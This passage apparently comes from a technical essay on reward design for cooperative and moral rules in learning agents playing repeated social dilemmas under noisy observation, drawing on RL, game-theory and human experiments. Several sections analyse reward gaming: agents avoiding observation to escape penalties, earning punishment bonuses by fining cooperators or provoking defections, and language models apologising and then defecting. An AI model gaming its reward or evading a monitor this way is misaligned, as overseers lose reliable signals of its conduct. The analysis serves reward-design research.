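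Assuming cooperation in unseen rounds is too generous only with partners that defect more than two thirds of the time when unseen. An agent trained on the true moves would cooperate without a signal whenever p is above 1/3, because b then equals p. The default therefore leads to the same conduct with any such partner. The same is true of the usual cooperator that prefers to defect out of sight. Seeing nothing lowers b to 0.64 for that partner, but the expected penalty for defecting is still 1.9. A penalty of 3p for defecting in an unseen round would also work for partners that mostly defect, but the scorer would need an up-to-date estimate of p.

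The same choice arises in single-agent learning. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework in which the environment always generates a reward, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The paper's example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The spill is still bad even though nobody is there to object, and the robot shouldn't treat the missing reward as a sign that all behaviour is equally desirable.

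*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) tested two ways of handling missing rewards, replacing them with zero and discarding the rounds without a visible reward. A simulated robot gained a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for watering a wet plant, but couldn't always see the reward. Both methods could lead to poor policies. Under the cooperator rule, if such rounds were discarded, the agent's behaviour in them would depend on chance or on what its network had learned from other rounds.

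Their alternative was to train a model to predict the missing rewards from the observed ones. This gave near-optimal policies in some environments, but the model could make wrong predictions in new situations. A reward model for the cooperator rule would have this problem if it was trained on partners that knew they were visible and then applied to partners that knew they weren't. To limit the harm from such errors, Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted a cautious method that samples several reward models and optimises for the average of the worst few.

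Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, go further and assume the worst about any reward the agent can never observe. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent never sees what the third path brings. It learns to take the gold, even if the third path leads to the chest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the agent defects without seeing its partner's move, the worst case is that the partner had cooperated, whereas cooperating can't break the rule. The cautious approach therefore leads to "assume cooperation", which gives up a point each time the partner had in fact defected, just as the agent in the illustration gives up the treasure if the chest is there.

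Pessimism can also stop an agent from trying actions whose rewards are just hard to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore run a second learning process that makes the agent seek out every reward it can observe. Their framework assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the correct reward or nothing, so the framework covers the 30% of rounds with no signal but not the misreadings in the other 70%.

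### Only the scorer makes mistakes

The scorer may also be the only one that observes moves with error. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and each sees clearly what the other does, but the scorer relies on a ceiling camera that misreads the partner's move with probability ε. The agent can't tell when the camera misreads a move.

If the partner cooperated, the scorer penalises the agent's defection with probability 1−ε, so the expected penalty is (1−ε)ξ. If the partner defected, the scorer wrongly penalises the agent's defection with probability ε, so the expected penalty is εξ. With ξ = 3 and ε = 0.1, these penalties are 2.7 and 0.3. The agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so it never violates the rule. With the usual cooperator, the agent defects 100 times in 1,000 rounds, always after a real defection by the partner, but the scorer wrongly records ten of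 these as violations.

Once ε rises above 1/3, the expected penalty for defecting against a defector exceeds 1, so the agent stops doing that too. The agent now cooperates unconditionally, even though the formula hasn't changed, because the scorer too often penalises permitted defections by mistake.

These two penalties give a range for ξ. It must be above 1/(1−ε), or the agent will exploit cooperators, and below 1/ε, or the agent won't defect against defectors. At ε = 0.1, any value between about 1.1 and 10 works. At ε = 1/3, the range is 1.5 to 3, and it disappears at ε = 0.5, where the camera is no better than chance. With a noisy scorer, a very large penalty is risky because it deters the agent from defecting against anyone, so its behavior no longer depends on what the other agent did.

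All this depends on the agent not knowing when the camera is wrong. If it learns that the camera misreads moves made in poor light, it can defect against cooperators in those rounds. An agent that could predict every error would commit true violations in 9% of rounds with the usual cooperator, the same rate as when the scorer uses its own record.

The results for two kinds of partner, as percentages of all rounds, are:

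| Arrangement | True, p = 0.9 | Recorded, p = 0.9 | True, p = 0.5 | Recorded, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy agent, scorer knows the truth | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Scorer uses the agent's record | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent and scorer have separate noisy sensors | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 30% unseen, default "no penalty" | 33.3 | 0 | 18.5 | 0 |
| 30% unseen, default "assume cooperation" | 6.3 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
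| Agent sees the truth, noisy scorer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

When p is 0.5, the agent behaves the same way whether the scorer knows the truth or uses the agent's record. A test against a partner that moves at random therefore can't distinguish the two arrangements. Tennant and colleagues tested their trained language models against random opponents, which was reasonable because every move was visible. Under noise, a tester would also need a partner that usually cooperates.

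### Agents that choose their partners

In all these calculations, the agent has to play whichever partner it meets. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let agents choose. They used populations of 16 agents and the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. There were nine types of agent. One was selfish and learned from the game payoff, and four learned from the utilitarian, cooperator-rule, equality and kindness rewards. The other four had antisocial versions of those rewards:

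- **Anti-utilitarian:** reward for a low total payoff.
- **Malicious:** a bonus for defecting against a partner that had cooperated.
- **Inequality:** reward for unequal payoffs.
- **Aggressive:** a bonus for every defection.

Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. Training lasted 30,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated it 20 times. In every episode, each agent saw the last move of all 15 others and picked one as a partner, and the pair played one round. Each agent had one neural network for choosing partners and another for choosing moves, both trained on the same reward. To keep agents exploring, the researchers had them pick a partner at random 10% of the time and a move at random 5% of the time. The penalty ξ was 5, and smaller values didn't change the overall results. Agents under the cooperator rule learned from this penalty alone,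 not from their game payoffs.

These agents quickly learned to cooperate almost all the time. Yet in the population where they were the majority, overall cooperation fell during the first 1,000 episodes and then settled at about 60%. Populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority reached about 70%.

The difference came from the partners they chose. Agents under the cooperator rule mostly picked anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which then consistently defected against them. Tennant and colleagues explain that the rule penalises only defection against a cooperator, so the safest partner is one that habitually defects.

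As a result, these agents earned less in the game than any other type. Their moral reward was still high in many populations, especially the one where they were the majority. In that population, the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents earned particularly high game payoffs. The player with the lower payoff in each pair averaged between 0.5 and 1 point there, compared with about 1.5 where utilitarian or kind agents were the majority.

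Agents under the cooperator rule were also unpopular with each other. They made up half of their population but received less than half of the choices. Many antisocial agents did seek them out, since exploiting them carried no penalty and didn't discourage them from playing again. But the anti-utilitarian agent avoided them, because a partner that always cooperates keeps the total payoff up.

In the population with a majority of kind agents, cooperation dropped to about 60% around episode 9,000 before recovering. Tennant and colleagues attribute the dip to a period when defecting still made an agent more likely to be chosen. Selfish agents mostly defected, but they cooperated nearly 40% of the time when equality agents were the majority. The equality agents never became fully cooperative, since mutual defection rewards them as much as mutual cooperation. Cooperation was lowest where anti-utilitarian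 agents were the majority.

In Tennant and colleagues' two-player experiments of 2023, agents under the cooperator rule never defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a selfish opponent exploited them every time. The newer experiment let agents choose their opponents, which the 2023 experiments did not, and agents under this rule sought out opponents that would exploit them.

The cooperative agents sometimes defected, both early in training and when they moved at random, so their reward depended on whom they played. An agent that always cooperated would never break the rule, whoever its partner was. If half of the random moves were defections, 2.5% of an agent's moves were accidental defections. These would lose it 0.125 points a round on average against a habitual cooperator and none against a habitual defector. The difference is tiny, but nothing else in the reward outweighed it.

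The combined reward would easily have outweighed it. An agent gets 3 points a round for cooperating with a habitual cooperator, and at most 1 for playing against a habitual defector. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against training on the cooperator rule alone when agents can choose partners, but much weaker evidence against adding the rule to a game payoff. Tennant and colleagues plan to study combinations of moral and selfish rewards.

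Partner choice can also support cooperation. Tennant and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did so among purely selfish agents, which gain from playing with cooperators and tend to pick them. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves a related result for agents that learn under two fixed rules for selecting partners, if the population is varied enough. Those rules are part of the environment, whereas the agents in the 2024 experiment learned their partner choices from a reward that ignored whether they were exploited.

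The experiment shows that an agent may seek out situations in which the rule can't penalise it, for example by avoiding partners it might wrong. It doesn't show whether an agent would also avoid finding out that a partner had cooperated, because every partner's last move was visible and correct, and no agent could choose not to look. Whether an agent would avoid that information depends on how the scorer treats an agent that hasn't looked.

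To test this, researchers would have to make looking an action. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) does this in a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large one at the other. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which lowers its score. Not looking is harmless here because the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it, so once the agent has learned the coins' values, its best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button.

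The same is true of the cooperator rule when the scorer uses the partner's actual actions. With a partner that cooperates half the time, looking is worth 0.35 points a round under the combined reward, because it helps the agent judge when defecting is likely to be safe. With the usual cooperator, looking is worth nothing because the agent cooperates whatever it sees.

When the scorer uses the agent's record, the agent's incentive to look depends on how the scorer treats missing observations. Suppose that looking doesn't reduce the agent's reward and the partner is the usual cooperator. An agent that always looks gains a point by defecting in the 18% of rounds where it sees a defection, or 0.18 points a round on average. If the scorer doesn't penalize defection when an observation is missing, an agent that never looks gains a full point every round, 0.82 more than one that always looks. If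 the scorer assumes cooperation instead, an agent that never looks gains nothing by defecting and is better off looking.

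## Setting how much forgiveness a reciprocity rule needs

Two agents that copy each other's last move can get stuck retaliating after a mistake. This can't happen with a partner that cooperates nine times in ten regardless of what the agent does. The reciprocity rule subtracts three points whenever an agent fails to copy its partner's last move, so an agent gets the same reward for copying a mistake as for copying a deliberate move.

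### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose A and B both play tit for tat and have been cooperating. In round 2, A means to cooperate but defects by mistake.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | D (mistake) | C | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | D | C | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0 | 4 |

The alternation continues until another error occurs, and each agent averages 2 points a round instead of 3. A perception error has the same effect. If B misreads a cooperative move as a defection, B defects in the next round, A copies that defection, and the same alternation begins.

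Another error can end the alternation in one of two equally likely ways. If the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until the next error.

Let x be the probability that an agent cooperates in a given round, and ε the error rate. Its partner cooperates in the next round if it correctly copies a cooperative move or miscopies a defection, so the new probability is (1−ε)x + ε(1−x), or ε + (1−2ε)x. For any error rate above 0 and below 1, this probability stays the same only at x = 0.5. In the long run, both agents cooperate in a quarter of rounds, both defect in a quarter, and one exploits the other in the remaining half. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.

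Lowering the error rate ε with a better sensor only slows the fall in cooperation toward 50%. At ε = 0.1, cooperation falls to about 55% within ten rounds. At ε = 0.001, it takes about 350 rounds to fall to 75%. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit for tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low noise levels.

An agent trained on the reciprocity reward alone has no reason to end a feud, because it loses three points for cooperating after a defection and nothing for continuing to defect. Under the combined reward, whether ending the feud is worthwhile depends on how much the agent values future rewards. If A cooperates when it is its turn to defect, as in round 4, and there are no further errors, it gets a game payoff of 3 in every round from then on, rather than alternating between 4 and 0. Without the moral penalty,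 this is worthwhile for any discount factor above 1/3. The three-point penalty for forgiving once raises that threshold to about 0.76.

### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, credit the resulting strategy, generous tit for tat, to Molander and to a 1992 paper by Nowak and Sigmund. This strategy always answers cooperation with cooperation, and forgives a defection with probability g by cooperating anyway.

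If g is too high, the partner does better by defecting. Write T, R, P and S for the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker payoffs, here 4, 3, 1 and 0. A partner that defects once and then cooperates again gains T − R, or one point. With probability 1 − g the agent retaliates, and the partner loses R − S, or three points. The defection doesn't pay if g is at most 1 − (T−R)/(R−S). A partner that always defects gets T when the agent forgives and P when it doesn't, which averages no more than R if g is at most (R−P)/(T−P). The highest safe level of forgiveness is the smaller of these limits:

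g = min{1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)}

With the payoffs used here, both limits are 2/3. With the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives 1/3, the level in Boerlijst and colleagues' version of the strategy.

Forgiving two defections in three restores most of the lost cooperation. Let x now be the probability that a generous agent intends to cooperate. At ε = 0.1, its partner sees cooperation with probability 0.1 + 0.8x. The partner intends to cooperate after all of those signals and after two thirds of the rest, so in the long run

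x = 2/3 + (1/3)(0.1 + 0.8x) = 0.7 + 0.267x

and x is about 0.95. If the errors are perception errors, the agents actually cooperate 95% of the time. If they are execution errors, one move in ten still comes out wrong, and actual cooperation is about 86%.

However, the formula's limit doesn't account for noise. An agent that misreads one move in ten responds less reliably to its partner's moves, so defecting becomes more attractive to the partner. Cooperating loses the partner one point but raises the chance that the agent cooperates next by (1−2ε)(1−g), for an expected gain of 3(1−2ε)(1−g) points. At ε = 0.1, the gain exceeds the loss only when g is below 1 − 1/2.4, or about 0.58. The table shows the effect of different levels of forgiveness at that error rate.

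| Forgiveness g | Cooperation between two such agents | Payoff to each | Payoff to a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 50% | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.33 | 86% | 2.71 | 2.20 |
| 0.58 | 94% | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 0.67 | 95% | 2.91 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 4.00 |

At g = 2/3, a partner that always defects gets more from a generous agent than another generous agent would. Reducing g to 0.58 removes that advantage and lowers cooperation by less than two percentage points. Most of the benefit comes from the first third of forgiveness, so a designer who is unsure of ε should set g well below the limit.

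Another reason not to set g exactly at the limit is that every partner then gets the same average payoff whatever it does, so a partner learning from its game payoff would have no reason to cooperate. Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies with this property equalizers.

### Accepting retaliation after a mistake

A generous player forgives deliberate defections as well as mistakes. Contrite tit for tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues trace to the economist Robert Sugden, avoids this by tracking who is at fault. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected when it was in good standing and the other player wasn't. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

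If A defects by mistake in round 2, it loses its good standing. In round 3, B retaliates without losing its good standing, while A cooperates and so regains its own. Both cooperate in round 4, so the mistake doesn't start a feud. A gains one point from its mistake and loses three from B's retaliation.

This works because A knows it made a mistake. If you know your rent payment bounced, you can accept your flatmate skipping the cleaning that week. But if you did pay and your flatmate misread the bank statement, the skipped cleaning looks like an offence against you.

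The same thing happens when B misreads a cooperative move by A. B believes A is in bad standing and defects. A knows it cooperated, so it concludes that B is in bad standing and defects in the next round. B thought its own defection was justified, so it sees A's as unprovoked. Each is following the rule correctly according to its own record, and they keep retaliating as they would under tit for tat.

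Contrition could still repair a misreading if both agents saw the same wrong signal. The misread agent would know that the shared record showed it defecting, and could accept the retaliation even though it had cooperated. When perception errors are private, the agents need generosity or some way to compare records.

The plain reciprocity rule penalises contrition because it subtracts three points when A cooperates after B's retaliation. The cooperator rule never penalises cooperation, so it doesn't penalise contrition. To reward contrition, a designer should make the penalty for failing to copy depend on standing, which requires storing both agents' standings as well as their last moves.

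Boerlijst and colleagues also discuss Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. Two such players recover from a mistaken defection after one round of mutual defection. But Pavlov is a poor model for a moral rule, because if it defects by accident against a partner that always cooperates, it keeps defecting and breaks the cooperator rule every time.

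### Noisy tournaments

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of two computer tournaments for repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies, and tit for tat won both. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues recovered the original code for the second tournament's 63 strategies and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs.

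Adding a 1% chance that a move would come out wrong reduced average cooperation from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. A strategy submitted by Otto Borufsen finished tenth. It plays much like tit for tat but has ways to escape from mutual defection and from alternating defections. Every 25 moves it also checks how often its opponent has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly hostile.

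Knight and colleagues also entered the original strategies in a field of 272. The best of them finished 16th without noise, 5th with 1% noise and 3rd with 5% noise. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the more elaborate entries were too complicated for Axelrod's cooperative, error-free tournament but useful once errors occurred.

This supports having some way to recover from errors, but it isn't evidence that more generosity is always better. The winner of the noisy 63-strategy tournament cooperated in 61% of its moves, less than the average and less than tit for tat's 70%. A tournament ranks strategies by their own payoffs, which come partly from exploiting weaker entries. The entrants also hadn't been told to expect noise, and many might have written more forgiving programs if they had.

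### How people respond to noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas at Harvard. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, one intended move in eight came out as its opposite. Players learned when this had happened to their own move but not when it had happened to their partner's. Cooperating cost a player some points and gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times as many. (In the game with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio is 3.)

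The researchers also tried lower error rates at the highest ratio. They counted a player as lenient if it kept cooperating right after its partner's first defection, and as forgiving if it went back to cooperating after punishing.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more lenient when a defection might have been a mistake, and many later gave this as their reason. But they were no more lenient at the higher error rate than at the lower one, which surprised the researchers.

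Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies best explained each player's moves. With an error rate of one in eight and the highest ratio, the most common cooperative strategy was tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. About 20% of players used it, compared with 7% for ordinary tit for tat. Its expected payoff was the highest of any strategy in use, at 29.7 points per game, slightly above tit for tat's 29.0 and far above the 21.0 for always defecting. The 20 strategies didn't include contrite tit for tat, so the estimates can't show whether players who knew of their own errors accepted retaliation for them.

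When cooperation brought little benefit, leniency was rarer and brought no advantage. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, always defecting was both the most common strategy and the most profitable. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's replication atlas lists one replication of the study, from 2016, as successful.

The errors in that experiment were in execution, whereas Aoyagi and colleagues studied errors in perception, with 206 players and a 90% chance of another round. In the final games, players cooperated in 46% of rounds when they saw every move correctly, 58% when both saw the same noisy signals, and 46% when each saw only their own noisy signal about the other. Noise didn't reduce cooperation, even when players had no shared record of what had happened.

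Players changed their strategies instead. An estimated 33% used lenient strategies when they saw moves correctly, compared with 48% with public signals and 51% with private ones. Tit for tat accounted for 18% of players with correct information, almost none with public signals and about 8% with private ones. The difference in leniency between correct and private signals wasn't statistically significant in these estimates, but a direct comparison of how players reacted to a first bad signal found significantly more leniency under both kinds of noise.

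With private signals, players using the most common cooperative strategy kept a score for their partner. The score starts at 0, rises by one for each good signal, falls by one for each bad one, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates when the score is at least 0. A partner with a score of 2 can therefore produce two bad signals in a row without provoking retaliation, but a single bad signal from a new partner provokes it. An estimated 20% of players used this strategy with private signals and none with correct information.

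### Apologies between language models

An apology may also end a feud. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four large language models in 8,640 short interactions. The researchers told two copies of the same model how a previous round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then made one more move.

When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were told that they had exploited their partner, they nearly always apologised, and after apologising they cooperated 96% and 99% of the time. Their partners cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time. Contrite tit for tat would also cooperate despite likely retaliation. Mistral Large 3 apologised even when its partner had exploited it. In all 30 such trials without further history, both copies apologised and then defected.

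In a second experiment, an apologising model could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5.5 did this in 29 of 30 trials and Gemini in 8 of 30, and mutual cooperation followed every time. Mistral did it in all 30 trials, but mutual cooperation followed in only one. For Claude Opus 4.8, mutual cooperation was less common after an apology with compensation (3 of 14) than after one without (9 of 16).

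Ufeoshi and colleagues let the models choose whether to apologise and compensate, so the results don't show that apologies or compensation caused cooperation. They also show that an agent could earn a reward for apologising and then defect, so the reward should depend on the agent's next move instead. The experiment had no errors for the models to explain. A message such as "I did cooperate" might help to repair a perception error, but testing this would require partners that had misread a move.

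### Writing forgiveness into the reward

The simplest change is to lower the penalty for cooperating after a defection. If the penalty is zero, the reciprocity rule becomes the cooperator rule, which permits forgiveness without encouraging it. An agent under the combined reward still gains a point by defecting whenever the rule allows it, provided the partner doesn't retaliate.

To encourage forgiveness, the scorer has to penalise some retaliation too. It should decide at random, before the agent moves, whether the agent should forgive this defection, and tell the agent the result. A small fixed penalty won't produce an agent that forgives half the time, because an agent that considers only the current round always retaliates when the penalty is below one point and never does when it is above. Applying the full penalty ξ at random, with probability g, has the same problem if the agent can't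 tell when it applies. With ξ = 3, the expected penalty is 3g, so the agent always retaliates when g is below 1/3 and never does when g is above.

Delaying retaliation helps only if new information, such as a corrected bank statement, can arrive in the meantime, or if the partner can cancel the retaliation by cooperating. Without either, two agents that copy each other's move from two rounds ago still end up cooperating only half the time.

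Requiring several observed defections is easier to implement, since the agent can see from its own record when retaliation is allowed. The table compares four rules at ε = 0.1, assuming that the scorer uses the agent's record and that the agent defects whenever the rule allows. The second column gives true violations of the cooperator rule against the usual cooperator, as a share of all rounds. The last two columns give the average payoffs of a partner that always defects and of one that alternates between defecting and cooperating.

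| Retaliation allowed after | True violations | Partner always defects | Partner alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observed defection | 9% | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| One, but forgiven with probability 0.58 | 3.8% | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| Two in a row | 1.6% | 1.57 | 3.23 |
| One, if at least two of the five moves before it also looked like defections | 2.0% | 1.30 | 2.19 |

Requiring two defections in a row protects cooperators best and still deters constant defection, but a partner can exploit it by defecting every other round. Fudenberg and colleagues found the same weakness in tit for two tats. Looking back over six moves largely removes this weakness but slightly increases violations. Against the usual cooperator, half of the remaining retaliation is unjustified under all four rules, because earlier defections give no information about that partner's latest move. A designer who can estimate p could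 use the belief b instead of a count.

These figures are for partners with fixed habits. When two agents both follow a rule with a long memory, each keeps counting the other's old defections, which can prolong mutual retaliation. A designer should therefore simulate two copies of the agent playing each other, starting from mutual defection as well as from cooperation, before choosing how many moves to count.

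## Rewarding punishment when the guilty are uncertain

Under a reciprocity rule, an agent responds to a defection by defecting itself. In many games it can instead reduce the defector's payoff, usually by giving up some of its own. Everyone benefits from the cooperation that follows, including those who didn't punish, so self-interested agents tend to leave punishing to others. A designer can fix this by rewarding agents for punishing defectors, but then the agent, or whoever computes its reward, has to know who defected.

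### How many of the punished are innocent

Suppose a camera flags 90% of defections but wrongly flags 5% of cooperative acts, and the agent fines everyone the camera flags. The table shows the results for 1,000 acts.

| Acts that are defections | Defectors fined | Cooperators fined | Share of fines that hit cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
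| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |

The camera is equally good in every row, but the rule's accuracy falls as cooperation spreads because there are fewer defectors to catch and false alarms slowly rise. So if most of the fined agents are innocent, that may be because the fines have worked.

Whether a fine deters defection doesn't depend on the share of acts that are defections. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and F the fine. A defector expects to lose dF and a cooperator expects to lose fF, so defecting adds (d − f)F to the expected fine. With this camera, it adds 0.85F. Defecting gains one point in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, so any fine above about 1.18 points deters it. If a camera flagged 90% of defections and 90% of cooperative acts, d − f would be zero and no fine would deter defection.

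A rule can therefore deter almost all defection while most of the agents it fines are innocent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the designer values. With a fine of three points, cooperators lose about 150 points per 1,000 acts through false alarms. Each defection lowers the two players' total payoff by two points, so if only total payoff mattered, the fines would be worthwhile once they prevented more than 75 defections. A designer who thinks nobody should be punished for cooperating would still object.

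### Earning the bonus without justice

The simplest rule gives the agent a bonus each time it fines a flagged partner. When 5% of acts are defections, the agent earns 92.5 bonuses per 1,000 acts, more than half of them for fining cooperators. Eliminating the camera's false alarms would therefore cut the agent's reward by about half. If the agent can choose where to work, it will earn more bonuses in bad light, where the camera makes more false alarms. The agent also earns bonuses from real defections, so it may learn to provoke them, for example by defecting first and then fining the partner for retaliating.

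In a simulator, the scorer can check who really defected. Suppose it gives the agent one point for fining a defector and subtracts two for fining a cooperator. Fining a flagged partner then raises the agent's expected score only if the chance of guilt is above two thirds. With this camera, the chance is that high only when more than 10% of acts are defections. Below that level, the agent stops fining to avoid punishing cooperators, so its partners can defect without risking a fine. If both sides keep learning, defections will tend to return to around 10% instead of disappearing.

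Competition can give agents another reason to punish the innocent. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that agents competing to be chosen as partners may punish cooperators to lower their standing. They also note that many earlier studies allowed only defectors to be punished. Such studies can't show whether agents would have punished anyone else.

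### Learning what counts as defection

In the matrix games so far, someone has labelled each move. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent learns which acts to punish. Its predictor, a neural network, takes in what the agent sees and what the other agents do, and gives a probability to each action open to a particular target. Training rewards the predictor for putting high probability on actions that reduce the agent's own game reward, with a small bonus for spreading the probability out. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, so the cut-off is one half when there are two actions.

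In the Prisoner's Dilemma this definition gives the usual answer, since a partner's defection always lowers the agent's payoff by three points. In other settings, an act that hurts the agent can be different from one that breaks a rule. A partner that justly retaliates against the agent still meets the definition, because it chooses the act that hurts the agent most, and the definition may miss an act that harms only a third party.

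The fine depends on the action's probability divided by the probability of the most harmful action. The most harmful action therefore carries the full fine, even if it does little harm. In a test where agents could contribute one of several amounts to a shared pool, the weights were 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two small contributions, and 0 for contributing in full.

The agent decides partly at random whether to punish. The probability of punishing starts at 1 and falls with the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce the target's defections. This reduces punishment wasted on a partner that won't change. It might also protect cooperators from a faulty sensor, because repeated false alarms would look like punishment that isn't working. But a partner that keeps defecting for long enough also largely escapes punishment.

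An agent can fine only the agents it can see, and the predictor receives −1 in place of the actions of those it can't. Cooperators are therefore never fined for an act that nobody saw, but agents who defect out of sight go unpunished. The method also has no step for handling misread actions, and none of the published tests include them.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in four games on small grids, with five training runs each. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gets one point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses two points if the coin is the partner's colour. Agents using the method learned to leave each other's coins alone faster than agents using any of the comparison methods. The method also did best in a game where some agents could pick forbidden berries that spoiled the harvest for the others.

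The researchers then removed parts of the method. The scores below are total game rewards, without the fines or the cost of imposing them.

| Version | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained predictor | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |
| Probability of punishing fixed at 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

With an untrained predictor, fines depend little on how agents behave, so d and f are nearly equal and the fines barely deter. Fixing the probability at 1 made little difference because the agents had learned to avoid punishment, so there were few occasions to punish. It did matter against opponents programmed always to defect, because the agent kept giving up reward to punish them.

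### When agents punish everything

One method in the Coin Game comparison rewards agents for enforcing their group's norms. Both agents using it ended up punishing every action. They earned bonuses for punishing but never learned to collect coins.

Tang and colleagues cite *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) as the source of this method, but that paper has a different model, in which a shared table determines how much each agent rewards or punishes the others. The method's name, "CNM" (Classifier Norm Model), and its bonus come from *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021).

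In that model, every agent can see all punishments. Each agent trains a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish, given what the punisher saw. An agent that punishes receives a bonus α if its classifier gives punishment a probability of at least one half, and a penalty β otherwise. An agent that doesn't punish receives neither. In the main experiments, β was twice α.

The two test games required agents to share unpleasant work and agree on which work to do. In one, they had to plant mostly one colour of berry, though they disagreed about which colour was best. In the other, they had to clean up one of two kinds of pollution. Agents with the classifier coordinated better than agents without it and earned more, even after the researchers subtracted the harm punishments caused. Total punishment stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game. Vinitsky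 and colleagues conclude that the gains came from a change in how agents used punishment.

The advantage was smaller but remained when each agent learned only from punishments it had seen itself, which is encouraging for settings with limited views. However, the games also showed agents' recent conduct through their colour. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted or the pollution it had last cleaned, and turned grey after eating, so a punisher could recognise a likely free-rider without having watched it.

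The norms weren't always good. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early planting and punishment happened to favour them. The researchers had to stop training the classifier after a fixed period, because earnings rose sharply and then fell when they let it continue. They suggest that agents may have punished cooperators while exploring at random, and that the classifier may then have learned to recommend doing so. Alternatively, the classifier may have forgotten how to treat bad behaviour once it became rare.

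The first explanation would also fit what happened in the Coin Game. The bonus depends on what agents punish, whether or not anyone did wrong. If two agents punish often enough early in training, their classifiers will predict punishment everywhere, and each further punishment will earn α and confirm the prediction. With only two agents, no wider group can correct them. Tang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it suggests that a designer should train the classifier on verified breaches, or at least check whether agents are earning the bonus for punishing cooperators.

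### How people punish under noise

Most experiments with people use a public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which benefits everyone but returns less to the contributor than they put in. Players then see what the others did and can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) had 339 people play for 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. Each player had 20 tokens a round and contributed all or none of them. In the noisy version, the public record showed 10% of contributions as "no contribution" but always showed failures to contribute accurately. Each token spent on regular punishment took three tokens from the target, up to a limit, while each token spent on strong punishment took six, without that limit.

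| Punishment | Contribution, no noise | Contribution, noise | Profit, no noise | Profit, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

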